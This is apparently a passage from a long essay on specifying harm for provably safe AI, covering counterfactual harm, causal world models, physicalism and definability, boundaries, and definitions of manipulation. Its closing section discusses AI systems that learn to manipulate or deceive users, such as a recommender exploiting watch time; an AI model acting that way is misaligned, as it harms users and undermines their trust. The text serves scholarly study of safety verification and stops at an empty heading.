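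With longer programs, the exact sum may take too much computation, and the verifier may have to estimate it by running the program many times and counting the outcomes. After 10,000 runs, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.0014 in either direction, which is too imprecise to show whether a true value of 0.02 exceeds the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank a proven upper bound above an estimate that only converges on the right answer.

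Among 100,000 users, each policy leads to about 2,000 losses. Under A, about 200 of them fall on the 10,000 vulnerable users, and under B all of them do. One more requirement separates the policies:

$$P(\text{loss} \mid \text{vulnerable}) \le 0.02$$

A passes and B fails, with a conditional probability of 0.20. The bound on the conditional probability is shorthand for $P(\text{loss} \wedge \text{vulnerable}) \le 0.02 \cdot P(\text{vulnerable})$, which the language could already express.

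If the modeller had instead written the single line `loss = flip(0.02)`, the two policies would be the same program, and no specification could distinguish them. The modeller could express the difference by adding the variable, so this is an omission rather than a limit of the language. The omission is easy to miss because the one-line program predicts the total number of losses perfectly.

### Three kinds of question

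*Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) defines three formal languages and proves each strictly more expressive than the one before. The first is for questions about what is likely, such as how likely a user who received some advice is to lose money. The second is for questions about what an action would cause, such as how likely users would be to lose money if the assistant gave them the advice. The third is for questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular user who took the advice and lost would have lost anyway.

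Their first proof uses two tiny models that fit the companion system well. In one, a coin toss decides whether the system makes an offer, and the user is distressed exactly when it does. In the other, the coin toss decides whether the user is distressed, and the system makes an offer exactly when she is. In both models, half of all conversations contain both an offer and distress, and half contain neither, so every statement about plain probabilities has the same truth value in both. But if we force the system to make an offer, the probability of distress is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. A language of plain probabilities therefore cannot express the difference between a system that causes distress and one that makes offers to people who are already distressed.

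Running a plain program and conditioning it on evidence is enough to answer the first kind of question. The second kind also requires overwriting the line that sets the action and running the program again. The third takes three steps, which *MultiVerse* (2019), a paper on causal reasoning with probabilistic programs, calls abduction, intervention and prediction: inferring which random choices probably produced what happened, overwriting the action, and rerunning the program with those same choices.

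Reusing the random choices makes the answer depend on details of the code that made no difference before. An example is the probability that a vulnerable user under policy B suffers a loss she would have avoided under policy A. The program might draw one number between 0 and 1, use it for both policies, and record a loss if it falls below `risk`. Anyone who loses at A's 2% risk then also loses at B's 20%, so the probability is $0.20 - 0.02 = 0.18$. If the program draws a separate number for each policy, the probability is $0.20 \times 0.98 = 0.196$. Each user's probability of loss under each policy is the same in both versions.

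A specification with counterfactual queries needs a world model that can answer them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of world models that puts a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and probabilistic causal models at levels 2 and 3. Richer questions can also take more computation. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, deciding whether a set of statements is consistent gets strictly harder with each richer kind of question in the simpler languages, but not for the most general queries.

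### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If a treatment's effect is independent of whether the patient would have survived untreated, 100 patients divide as follows.

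| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have survived untreated, survive | 50 | 40 |
| Would have survived untreated, die | 0 | 10 |

The last row gives the probability of the harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, so no statement about their average effects distinguishes them. Ibeling and Icard use a similar pair to prove that the third kind of question can express distinctions that the second kind cannot.

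The general definition compares the action taken, $a$, with a default action, $\bar a$, such as giving no treatment. In circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced and $U$ is the person's utility. Only cases in which she would have been better off count, each weighted by how much better. Benefit is the mirror image, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. For the two treatments, that is $0.3 - 0 = 0.4 - 0.1$. Anyone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, while an objective that gives harm extra weight favours treatment 1. The extra weight can make a practical difference. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted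 to trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

Dalrymple and colleagues take their definition of harm, with its default utility, from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). The original definition gives a yes-or-no answer and uses a more elaborate notion of cause, in which one may hold some facts fixed while changing the action. In one of the paper's examples, Bob is injured when his self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. He would have been hurt worse if it had done nothing. But if one holds fixed that his car didn't hit the stationary one, he would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. It did not *strictly* harm him, because the real alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered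 clear. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car did strictly harm him.

Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can blame the wrong person. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not shoot, the officer's decision counts as harm, although the soldier would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues offer a counterexample in which a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If the guidelines set the default action, the formula gives zero harm because the doctor took that action. Richens and colleagues would use "no treatment" as the default when the question is whether the drug itself harmed the patient.

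### What the default and the utility scale leave out

Neither paper gives a general method for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States with one who leaves none in Europe, and find that the waiter is harmed only in the first case. The two cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, so only the default can distinguish them.

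Their example ties the default to what people can usually expect. This is reasonable for tips but awkward for a system that treats everybody badly. If hidden fees are normal and the modeller takes the normal outcome as the default, a company that hides its fees harms nobody by that standard. The modeller can choose a more generous default, but that choice is made outside the formal language, and it determines which complaints count as harm.

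A single utility scale can also hide harms. Beckers and colleagues deliberately bundle everything that matters to the person into one outcome variable with a single utility. Suppose an assistant lies to a user about a pension and she ends up richer. If utility measures only money, the lie counts as harmless. The modeller can include being deceived in the outcome and subtract utility for it. But if the lie lowers utility by 0.1 and the better pension raises it by 0.2, she still counts as better off. A separate rule against lying would avoid this trade-off, but it would no longer use the definition of harm. Both definitions also take the utility function as given, so if a system changes what a person wants, the modeller has to decide whether her old or new preferences count.

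Another problem is that nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that a randomised trial can establish how each group fares but not how the two outcomes are related in the same person. In the example above, a trial that found 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it would be compatible with any probability of harm from 0 to 0.2. A verifier can still use 0.2 as a cautious bound, but a world model that puts the figure at exactly 0.1 contains an assumption that no such trial can check.

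Sawant and Stensrud also show that minimising harm can rank treatments in a circle. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects). Without treatment, one patient in six ends at 1 and the rest at 4. With strong antibiotics, half end at 2 and half at 5. With weak ones, five in six end at 3 and one in six at 6. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. They recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which are all 3.5 here.

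The circle arises because this version of the definition counts how many people are harmed but not how badly. Richens and colleagues' formula weights each harm by its size, so with the same utilities, harm and benefit cancel in all three comparisons and the circle disappears. Expected utility cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on what actually happens will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment.

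### People as sets of possible behaviours

All of these calculations assume a model of how people respond. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest keeping the model interpretable by representing each person as a set of possible behaviours, without saying which are likely. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

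Checking a system against every choice a person might make works well when the system can keep people safe whatever they do. A model of a pedestrian might allow her to wait, walk or run into the road, and the verifier would check that the car stops in time in each case. The method works badly when the harm depends on a person's own choices. If the model of a gambler allows him to bet all his savings whatever the system says to him, then no system that takes bets can meet a rule against ruinous betting. The model also shows no difference between a system that urges him to bet and one that only takes the bet.

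A behaviour here is a rule from what a person has seen to what she does next. It contains no variable for what she believes or why she acts. Suppose two people sign up for a subscription, one knowing it costs £10 a month and the other believing it is free. A cautious modeller who doesn't know which is which allows both of them to do anything a customer might do. Their sets of allowed behaviours are then identical, so no predicate on the model is true of the mistaken customer and false of the informed one.

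The modeller could instead require that the system sign up nobody who would have declined if it had shown her the price clearly. Since the set includes people who would decline, a system meets this rule only by always showing the price clearly (or by signing nobody up). That may be a good rule, but it concerns what the screen shows. A customer who sees "£10" and takes it for a yearly price is still mistaken, and the model cannot represent her mistake.

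Probabilistic programs don't inherently have this limit, because a modeller can add a variable for belief. The language memo is designed for writing programs about what people think, including what they think about each other's thinking. Suppose half of all users believe a subscription is free and the other half know the price, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second sign up. Then 40% of all users sign up by mistake, and four in five subscribers are mistaken. With a variable for belief, a specification can limit $P(\text{signed} \wedge \text{mistaken})$ to 0.05, which this system exceeds. Causal definitions of manipulation use such variables.

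Sign-up records alone cannot supply the figures for belief, however. They show only that half of all users subscribe, and they would look the same if everybody knew the price and half of them wanted the service. More sign-up data would not separate the two explanations. Dalrymple and colleagues report the same problem in learning people's goals from their behaviour: most sources of data do not single out one answer, even in unlimited quantity, and the result can be very sensitive to the modeller's assumptions about how people choose. Asking users what they think the price is would help here, but it adds assumptions about how honestly and carefully they answer.

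Such models also take a lot of work, because each program describes only one situation. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) proposes treating memo as the general theory of how minds work, from which programs for particular situations follow. The theory draws on rational decision-making and Bayesian inference, so anyone modelling a confused or worn-down user has to specify how she departs from both.

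A modeller can combine the two approaches by including a variable for belief and letting the share of mistaken users lie anywhere in a range. The verifier then has to establish the bound for the worst case in that range, so fewer systems pass as the range widens.

### Rights and acceptable rates

A limit of 0.02 on the probability of loss lets an assistant with a million users cause about 20,000 losses. This may be tolerable if the losses are small sums of money, but suppose the assistant instead passes a user's private messages to her employer. She would have a complaint however rarely this happened, and a specification that permits it in one case in fifty seems to replace her right with an acceptable rate of violations. Some of the vocabulary of guaranteed-safe AI encourages this worry. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to encode "societal risk criteria", and they describe regulation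 that would limit the yearly frequency of harmful events of a given size.

The language doesn't force anyone to choose a positive rate, though. A designer can write

$$P(\text{disclosed} \wedge \neg\text{consented}) = 0$$

and Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers includes proofs that the probability of failure is zero relative to the world model. Such a proof is realistic when the rule concerns something the system's designers control, for instance if the assistant has no access to the messages at all. It is much harder to prove that the employer will *never* learn what the messages say, since a colleague might tell him.

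Zero thresholds can also conflict. If a user confides that she plans to hurt somebody, the assistant cannot both keep every confidence and warn everyone in danger. Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch for self-driving cars uses a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, in which each rule may be a temporal formula, a probability bound or a cost. A designer could use a rulebook to rank a prohibition above every rule about efficiency, but people still have to decide which of two rights should come first.

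Another reply to the objection is to limit each person's risk separately. Requiring $P(\text{loss}_i) \le 0.02$ for every user $i$ is meant to rule out policy B, which exposes some users to a 20% risk. But a person's probability of loss depends on what the model records about her. In the one-line program, every user has a 2% risk under policy B too, so a verifier would prove that policy B satisfies the requirement.

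A per-person bound also limits only each user's risk beforehand. Under policy A, everyone has the same 2% risk, and about 20,000 of the million users still lose money. If the losses are independent, each user's risk would have to be below about one in a hundred million to keep the probability that *anyone* loses money below 1%.

A designer can add a second requirement, $P(\text{loss} \wedge \neg\text{compensated}) = 0$, to compensate those who do lose. Unlike the refund clause in the LTL example, this duty has a real effect, because a loss does not by itself violate the specification. But it has that effect only because the first requirement tolerates some losses, which is what the objection was about.

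## What physical world models can and cannot say about harm

Someone writing a probabilistic program must think of each variable before using it in a specification, whereas many variables are already defined in physics. Collisions are easy to state in terms of positions, and overdoses in terms of concentrations. It is less clear whether a complete physical description would also determine who consented to what or who was cruel to whom, and whether anyone could write the answer as a formula. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, partly using a theorem from logic.

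### Proofs that reach down to physics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of world models on which sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics are level 4. Only level 5 ranks higher, and it has no world model because it requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

Let $X$ be the set of detailed states, and let $f$ give, for each of them, a probability distribution over the next. Let $A$ be the set of coarse states, with dynamics $g$, and let $a$ link each detailed state to the coarse states that may stand for it. The abstraction is sound if

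$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$$

where each side reads from left to right. Roughly, if we take one detailed step and then coarsen the result, we must end up somewhere we could also have reached by coarsening first and taking one coarse step.

Suppose a robot arm moves at most 3 cm per step along a track, and a coarse model divides the track into 10 cm cells. An arm in cell 4 could be anywhere in that cell, so the model must allow it to be in cell 3, 4 or 5 next. If the model allowed only cells 4 and 5, a verifier might prove that the arm never touches a person in cell 3 when the real arm can. But the sound model also allows movements the real arm can't make. After two steps it allows cells 2 to 6, while the real arm has moved at most 6 cm and must still be in cells 3 to 5. The verifier will therefore reject some safe arrangements.

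Nobody could compute with a model of every particle in a hospital, and Dalrymple and colleagues name computational complexity as one of the main challenges. They suggest building each model from more detailed ones, as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. The idea comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), in which the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose to formalise the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use and to bound the error at each stage. One reason to model systems in such physical detail is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about software doesn't cover.

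Their plan also needs devices that act only after checking a proof. In a scenario where terrorists want to release a virus, the molecule-design AI, the DNA synthesiser and the drones for spreading the virus would each need a proof of safety before operating.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. The paper adds that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is probably impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the worry about physics that current theories are, as far as anyone can tell, completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. This seems a good reply for most harms to people, since a better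 theory of gravity is unlikely to change whether a car hit somebody.

### Collisions, doses and pathogens

A collision is the easiest case. If $x_c$ and $x_p$ are the positions of a car and a pedestrian, the requirement is that always

$$\lVert x_c - x_p \rVert > r$$

for some safe distance $r$. The formula leaves out who had right of way, but engineers rarely need to settle that in order to prevent the collision.

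Checking whether a dose is safe requires a model of how the body clears the drug. When a pump infuses a drug at a constant rate $R$, the concentration in the patient's blood settles at $R/k$, where $k$ is the volume of blood the body clears of the drug per hour. At 10 mg an hour and a clearance of 5 litres an hour, the concentration settles at 2 mg per litre. If patients' clearances range from 2 to 5 litres an hour, it could reach 5 mg per litre. The pump would then violate a specification with a limit of 4 mg per litre, and the hospital would have to slow it to 8 mg an hour.

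The laws of physics do not supply the range of clearances or the limit of 4, which are facts about human bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity does not follow from physics alone, and they say that modellers must infer such facts from data, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Once a modeller has done so, a physical model can include these facts, and "toxic" is a statement about concentrations and cells like any other.

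Physical terms are enough to specify some harms from pathogens but not others. Dalrymple and colleagues give a machine that provably cannot synthesise the sequences on a list as an example of a task with a simple specification. In their fuller sketch, the machine must reject anything that *could help* somebody make a pathogen. Whether something could help depends on what people know and intend. Two laboratories may order the same fragment of a virus, one for a vaccine and the other for a weapon, and a model of molecules alone would represent both orders identically.

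Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans", but argue that easier specifications would already bring large gains, such as one that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Which principles, such as Asimov's laws of robotics, can be made precise enough to prove is on their list of open problems. They also argue that proof is the only guaranteed protection, because computers have finitely many states, so a safety property that has no proof must have some violation that a powerful AI system could find. This argument only applies to properties that somebody has already written down. For bots that manipulate the media, they suggest demanding proof that an account belongs to a human, which would block honest bots without stopping manipulative people.

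### What merging loses

A sound abstraction must cover everything the world can do, but it need not preserve any particular distinction between states of the world. For example, a model with a single state that always leads back to itself is a sound abstraction of every possible world, but nobody could state any harm in it.

The example of the care robot showed that no predicate on coarse states can separate two situations that the model merges. The same is true of whole courses of events. Let $\alpha$ map each detailed state to its coarse state, and take two detailed traces $w$ and $w'$ with

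$$\alpha(w_t) = \alpha(w'_t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The two histories have identical coarse traces, so every temporal formula has the same truth value on both. Probability bounds and hyperproperties can't distinguish them either, because a probability bound adds up the probabilities of coarse traces and a hyperproperty compares coarse traces with one another. A designer therefore can't separate the two histories by replacing the logic while keeping the same states.

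Suppose a surgical robot performs the same hernia operation on two patients under anaesthetic. Anna agreed to hers, but Beth refused and the hospital went ahead anyway. If the world model describes only the patient's body and the instruments during the operation, and these go through the same coarse states in both cases, then every specification written in terms of that model treats the two operations alike. A designer can forbid incisions, which denies Anna her treatment, or permit them, which leaves Beth unprotected.

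The obvious remedy is to start the trace earlier and add a variable for whether the consent form has been signed. The rule $\neg\text{cut}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{signed}$ then requires a signature before any incision. This distinguishes Anna from Beth, but other pairs of patients remain indistinguishable.

| What the model describes | Two cases it may still merge |
|---|---|
| The body and the instruments during the operation | One patient agreed, the other refused |
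| Also whether the form has a signature | One patient signed after an explanation, the other thought the form was for a scan |
| Also every word of the consultation | One patient followed the explanation, the other was too drowsy to follow it but gave the same answers |
| Also the complete physical state of the patient's brain | One patient's surgeon was qualified, the other's was an impostor |

Even a perfect description of the patient may therefore be too narrow to settle whether she is right, or even what she thinks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge have led philosophers to widely accept that two people who match molecule for molecule can differ in the content of their thoughts. In Putnam's best-known case, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different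 chemical composition. When people there think "water", they are thinking about that liquid, even if their brains match ours (apart from the water in them). A modeller who wants to know exactly what a patient agreed to may have to include her surroundings and her past.

### From supervenience to a definition

Most philosophers who call themselves physicalists would expect a model that included every physical fact, anywhere in the world, to be enough to determine which wrongs occur. They hold that everything *supervenes* on the physical, which means that no two situations can differ in any way without differing physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* lists moral and social items among the things that don't seem physical at first glance but that physicalists include in this thesis.

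If wrongs supervene on physical facts, it is tempting to conclude that some physical formula defines them. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Two possible worlds that match in every physical respect also match in which acts are wrongs.
2. Some theory $T$ describes both the physical facts and the wrongs, and any two structures that satisfy $T$ and match in their physical vocabulary also match in which acts are wrongs.
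3. If $T$ is a theory in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every object" and "there is an object"), then by Beth's definability theorem there is a formula $\varphi$, in physical vocabulary only, such that $T \vdash \forall x\,(\text{Wrong}(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x))$.
4. So a specification can state every wrong in physical terms, by using $\varphi$.

Logicians say that a theory like $T$ defines "wrong" *implicitly*, and Beth's theorem turns this into an explicit definition. To see why, make a copy $T'$ of the theory that uses a new word, "wrong\*", wherever $T$ has "wrong". Because the physical vocabulary fixes the wrongs, $T$ and $T'$ together imply that if an act $c$ is wrong, it is also wrong\*. A proof uses only finitely many sentences, so we can gather the ones from $T$ on one side and the ones from $T'$ on the other:

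$$T \wedge \text{Wrong}(c)\ \vdash\ T' \rightarrow \text{Wrong}^*(c)$$

The two sides share only the physical vocabulary and the name $c$. By Craig's interpolation theorem, some formula $\varphi(c)$ in this shared vocabulary follows from the left side and implies the right, and that formula is the definition. Brandom also applies Craig's and Beth's theorems to supervenience in lecture notes on naturalism.

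Beth's theorem is not in dispute, but the step from worlds to structures is open to question because supervenience concerns only worlds that are really possible. The theorem requires agreement across *all* structures that satisfy $T$, and a first-order theory usually has some that no physicist would accept as a possible world. Hellman and Thompson (1975), in *Physicalism*, therefore separate determination from reduction. Physical truth may determine every other truth across the real possibilities even if some terms have no physical definition.

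The person trying to leave an arrangement is a small example. Suppose the basic vocabulary describes only which situations can follow which and which are exits. These facts determine whether she can get out in a finite number of steps, but no first-order formula in that vocabulary defines "she can get out" for arrangements of every size. Any first-order theory of such arrangements is also true of structures with infinitely long chains, and in some of those it leaves open whether she can get out, so Beth's theorem doesn't apply. The temporal operator $\mathbf{EF}$ can express the property. The failure therefore comes from the choice of logic, and a wrong that first-order physics cannot define might still be definable in a richer language.

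The claim that wrongs supervene on the physical also depends on what counts as physical, which is a problem while physics is unfinished. *Determination and logical truth* (Hellman 1985) defends physicalism against the objection that its basis is indeterminate. A world model has a more definite basis, because its variables are listed. But wrongs may then fail to supervene on the listed variables, as happened with Anna's and Beth's operations in the first model.

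If a model has finitely many states and the state determines whether a wrong occurs, the wrong can always be defined by listing every state in which it occurs, joined by "or". But the list may be too long to write out. A model with 300 yes-or-no variables has $2^{300}$ states, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to know which states belong on the list. Beth's theorem does not help with this, because its proof extracts the definition $\varphi$ from a theory that already determines every case, and nobody has such a theory of wrongs.

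Philosophers disagree about whether one can consistently accept determination without reduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that the idea was meant to avoid stronger relations such as identity or definability, and notes that this is controversial. *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism* (2000) argues that anyone who accepts physicalism about what exists must also accept reductionism about it. Even if that is right, learning that cruelty is a physical property doesn't give a designer a formula for it.

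### Does cruelty have a physical pattern?

A usable definition has to be much shorter than a list of states, which is possible only if the listed states have something in common. Some philosophers deny that the states covered by a concept like cruelty do. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that they are called thick because they combine evaluation with non-evaluative description. Calling an act cruel condemns it and also partly describes it, whereas calling it wrong only condemns it.

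Giving the verifier only the description requires separating it from the evaluation, and John McDowell doubted that this is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls his reasoning the disentangling argument. If "cruel" were a description with disapproval added, someone who didn't understand why people disapprove could learn the description and correctly identify new cases. McDowell saw no reason to expect this. Cruel acts include hiding a diabetic's insulin, laughing at a stammer and leaving a letter unanswered, and it is hard to find a physical feature that they share. Physically similar acts can also differ in whether they are cruel. A nurse who leaves a door open is kind to a patient who fears the dark and may be cruel to one who is ashamed to be seen.

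Philosophers call a concept with no such common feature *shapeless*. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible must accept that they are shapeless in non-evaluative terms, along with radical holism and particularism. Holism here means that whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the rest of the situation. Particularism is the view that no finite set of exceptionless principles gives the descriptive conditions for a moral verdict. All of this is compatible with supervenience, because every cruel act could differ physically from every kind act even if the cruel acts had nothing physical in common.

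Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 with an argument about learning. People learn a word like "cruel" from finitely many examples and then largely agree about new cases. If cruel acts had nothing in common in descriptive terms, it would be a mystery what people had learned. Jackson, Pettit and Smith concluded that there must be some pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) finds no compelling argument against shapelessness in their reasoning and regards particularism as still a live option.

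The argument from learning seems to show that some pattern exists, since a human brain can store only a finite amount. But it doesn't show that the pattern is short or natural in the vocabulary of physics. One physical formula that would probably work is an enormous one that simulates the brain of a competent judge looking at the scene. Using it in a specification would amount to asking the judge, but with much more computation. For a designer who hopes to define "cruel" in terms of positions and forces, a pattern that complicated is little more useful in practice than no pattern at all.

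Shapelessness may also have little to do with ethics. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain it. Coins, cheques and database entries used as payment have no more in common physically than cruel acts do, yet specifications often mention payments. They can do so because banks keep accounts and the modeller can add a variable that tracks them, whereas no such accounts exist for cruelty.

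Dalrymple has become more optimistic that AI systems can find the pattern. Posting as davidad in *Dialogue* (January 2026), he proposed, as a thesis for debate, that frontier language models had "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good" somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If he is right, this gives some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but the pattern would be in the weights of a neural network, and nobody would have a physical definition to give to a verifier.

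### Drawing a boundary around a person

Another approach tries to define only one important kind of wrong, interference with a person, in terms of cause and information. The AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out the mathematics, and Dalrymple wants to use it in safety specifications.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the state of the world at each time $t$ into four parts. $V_t$ is the inside of a living system, which he calls its viscera. $E_t$ is the environment. Between them lies a boundary with an active part $A_t$, through which the system acts, and a passive part $P_t$, through which it perceives. For a person, $P$ would include her eyes and ears and $A$ her hands and voice. Influence is supposed to enter through $P$ and leave through $A$. Critch measures how far the world departs from this in each direction:

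$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big)$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits we learn about one quantity from another when we already know the quantities after the bar. $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values over time, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

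Suppose a blade is in the environment with probability one half, the patient has no warning, and her tissue is cut at the next step if and only if the blade is there. Knowing whether the blade is there then gives one bit of information about her insides that her senses did not, so infiltration is 1. If a sign on the wall makes her step back instead, the influence first reaches her eyes, and infiltration is 0. The formula treats stabbing, poisoning, infection and a forced implant as causes that reach the inside without going through the senses. Exfiltration covers intrusions such as a device that reads a person's thoughts directly from her brain.

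Measuring infiltration adds something to a purely physical model, which represents the blade and the skin but doesn't identify the blade as an intruder. However, if the blade is certain to strike, its presence removes no uncertainty, so infiltration is 0 even though the patient is just as badly cut. A definition can cover this case by including what would happen to her insides if somebody moved the blade. This requires a causal world model, because it depends on the effects of an action.

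In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple says that he ultimately wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He borrows these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. He also agrees that boundaries won't be enough for all of safety and that designers would have to specify goods such as clean air and water separately. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as saying that an AI system that only protects boundaries could stop people dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing that boundary. The same post objects that a finite list of rules such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" would not ensure humanity's survival and could lead to a dystopia.

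Surgery is also difficult for the proposal, because a surgeon's blade infiltrates Anna as much as it does Beth. Dalrymple gives almost the same example, in which a patient consents to have a tumour cut out but an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the blade. Critch answers that a crossing need not be a violation if it respects the *decision rule* of the system whose boundary it crosses, meaning the rule by which the system's inside and its perceptions lead to its next actions. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, each opens by its own rule, so neither violates the other. Dalrymple thinks a full theory of such "boundary protocols" would be strictly better than boundaries alone, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics. Until somebody does, a designer has to write a separate rule for consent, which brings the difficulties about signatures and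 drowsy patients.

It is also hard to say where a boundary lies. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports the objection that if a model's variables describe small regions of space and time, a fixed set of them can't follow a grasshopper that may hop either way. A modeller could use more abstract variables, such as "the grasshopper's surface, wherever it is", but that adds another abstraction, which may also merge distinct cases. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agency, doubts that every boundary divides neatly into an active and a passive part, since both sides may control some features, or neither. Other commenters ask when a baby acquires a boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much of a toxin somebody may put into another person. Carbon dioxide from one person's breath enters other people's blood, so a limit of exactly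 zero infiltration might forbid breathing in company. People would have to choose a threshold without guidance from the definition.

These problems look manageable for a hospital robot that must not cut anyone who has refused, because patients mostly stay where they are and a hospital can record refusals. The definition helps least when nothing touches the patient. Infiltration is 0 whether a lie or an honest explanation persuades her to sign the consent form, because she hears both. Researchers disagree about whether a better definition of boundaries could count the lie as a violation.

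## Manipulation and deception

A patient may sign the same form after hearing either a lie or an honest explanation. The two differ in what the speaker was trying to do and in what the patient came to believe. Philosophers discuss such cases as manipulation, but they don't agree on a definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the proposed definitions out of concern that AI systems may learn to manipulate people even though no designer intended it. It identifies four axes along which the definitions differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

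### The four axes

An AI system has an *incentive* to change what somebody does or believes if the change increases its reward in training. For example, a recommender trained to maximise watch time could benefit from drawing users into a long video series, since people who have already spent hours on one tend to carry on. A system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is *covert* to the degree that the person doesn't know how it is trying to change her. The fourth axis is whether the influence does *harm*.

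An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a system with random settings could in principle manipulate someone by luck. But a definition without intent covers accidents, such as when a system tries random actions while it learns and happens on a manipulative one. People also disagree about whether manipulation is always harmful. Changing the default on an organ donor form greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others think that bypassing people's deliberation is itself a harm.

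Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. A person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. Deception is intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, which can also work without false beliefs.

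Coercion is the easiest of these to state formally. It leaves the victim only one acceptable option and relies on her choosing it rationally, so a branching-time logic can describe it:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{demand} \rightarrow \mathbf{EF}(\text{acceptable} \wedge \neg\text{complied})\big)$$

Whenever the system makes a demand of a person, some path must lead to an outcome she finds acceptable without her complying. A blackmailer breaks this rule because no acceptable outcome follows if the victim refuses. The modeller still has to say which outcomes are acceptable. Persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart, because both can leave every option open.

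### Measured influence

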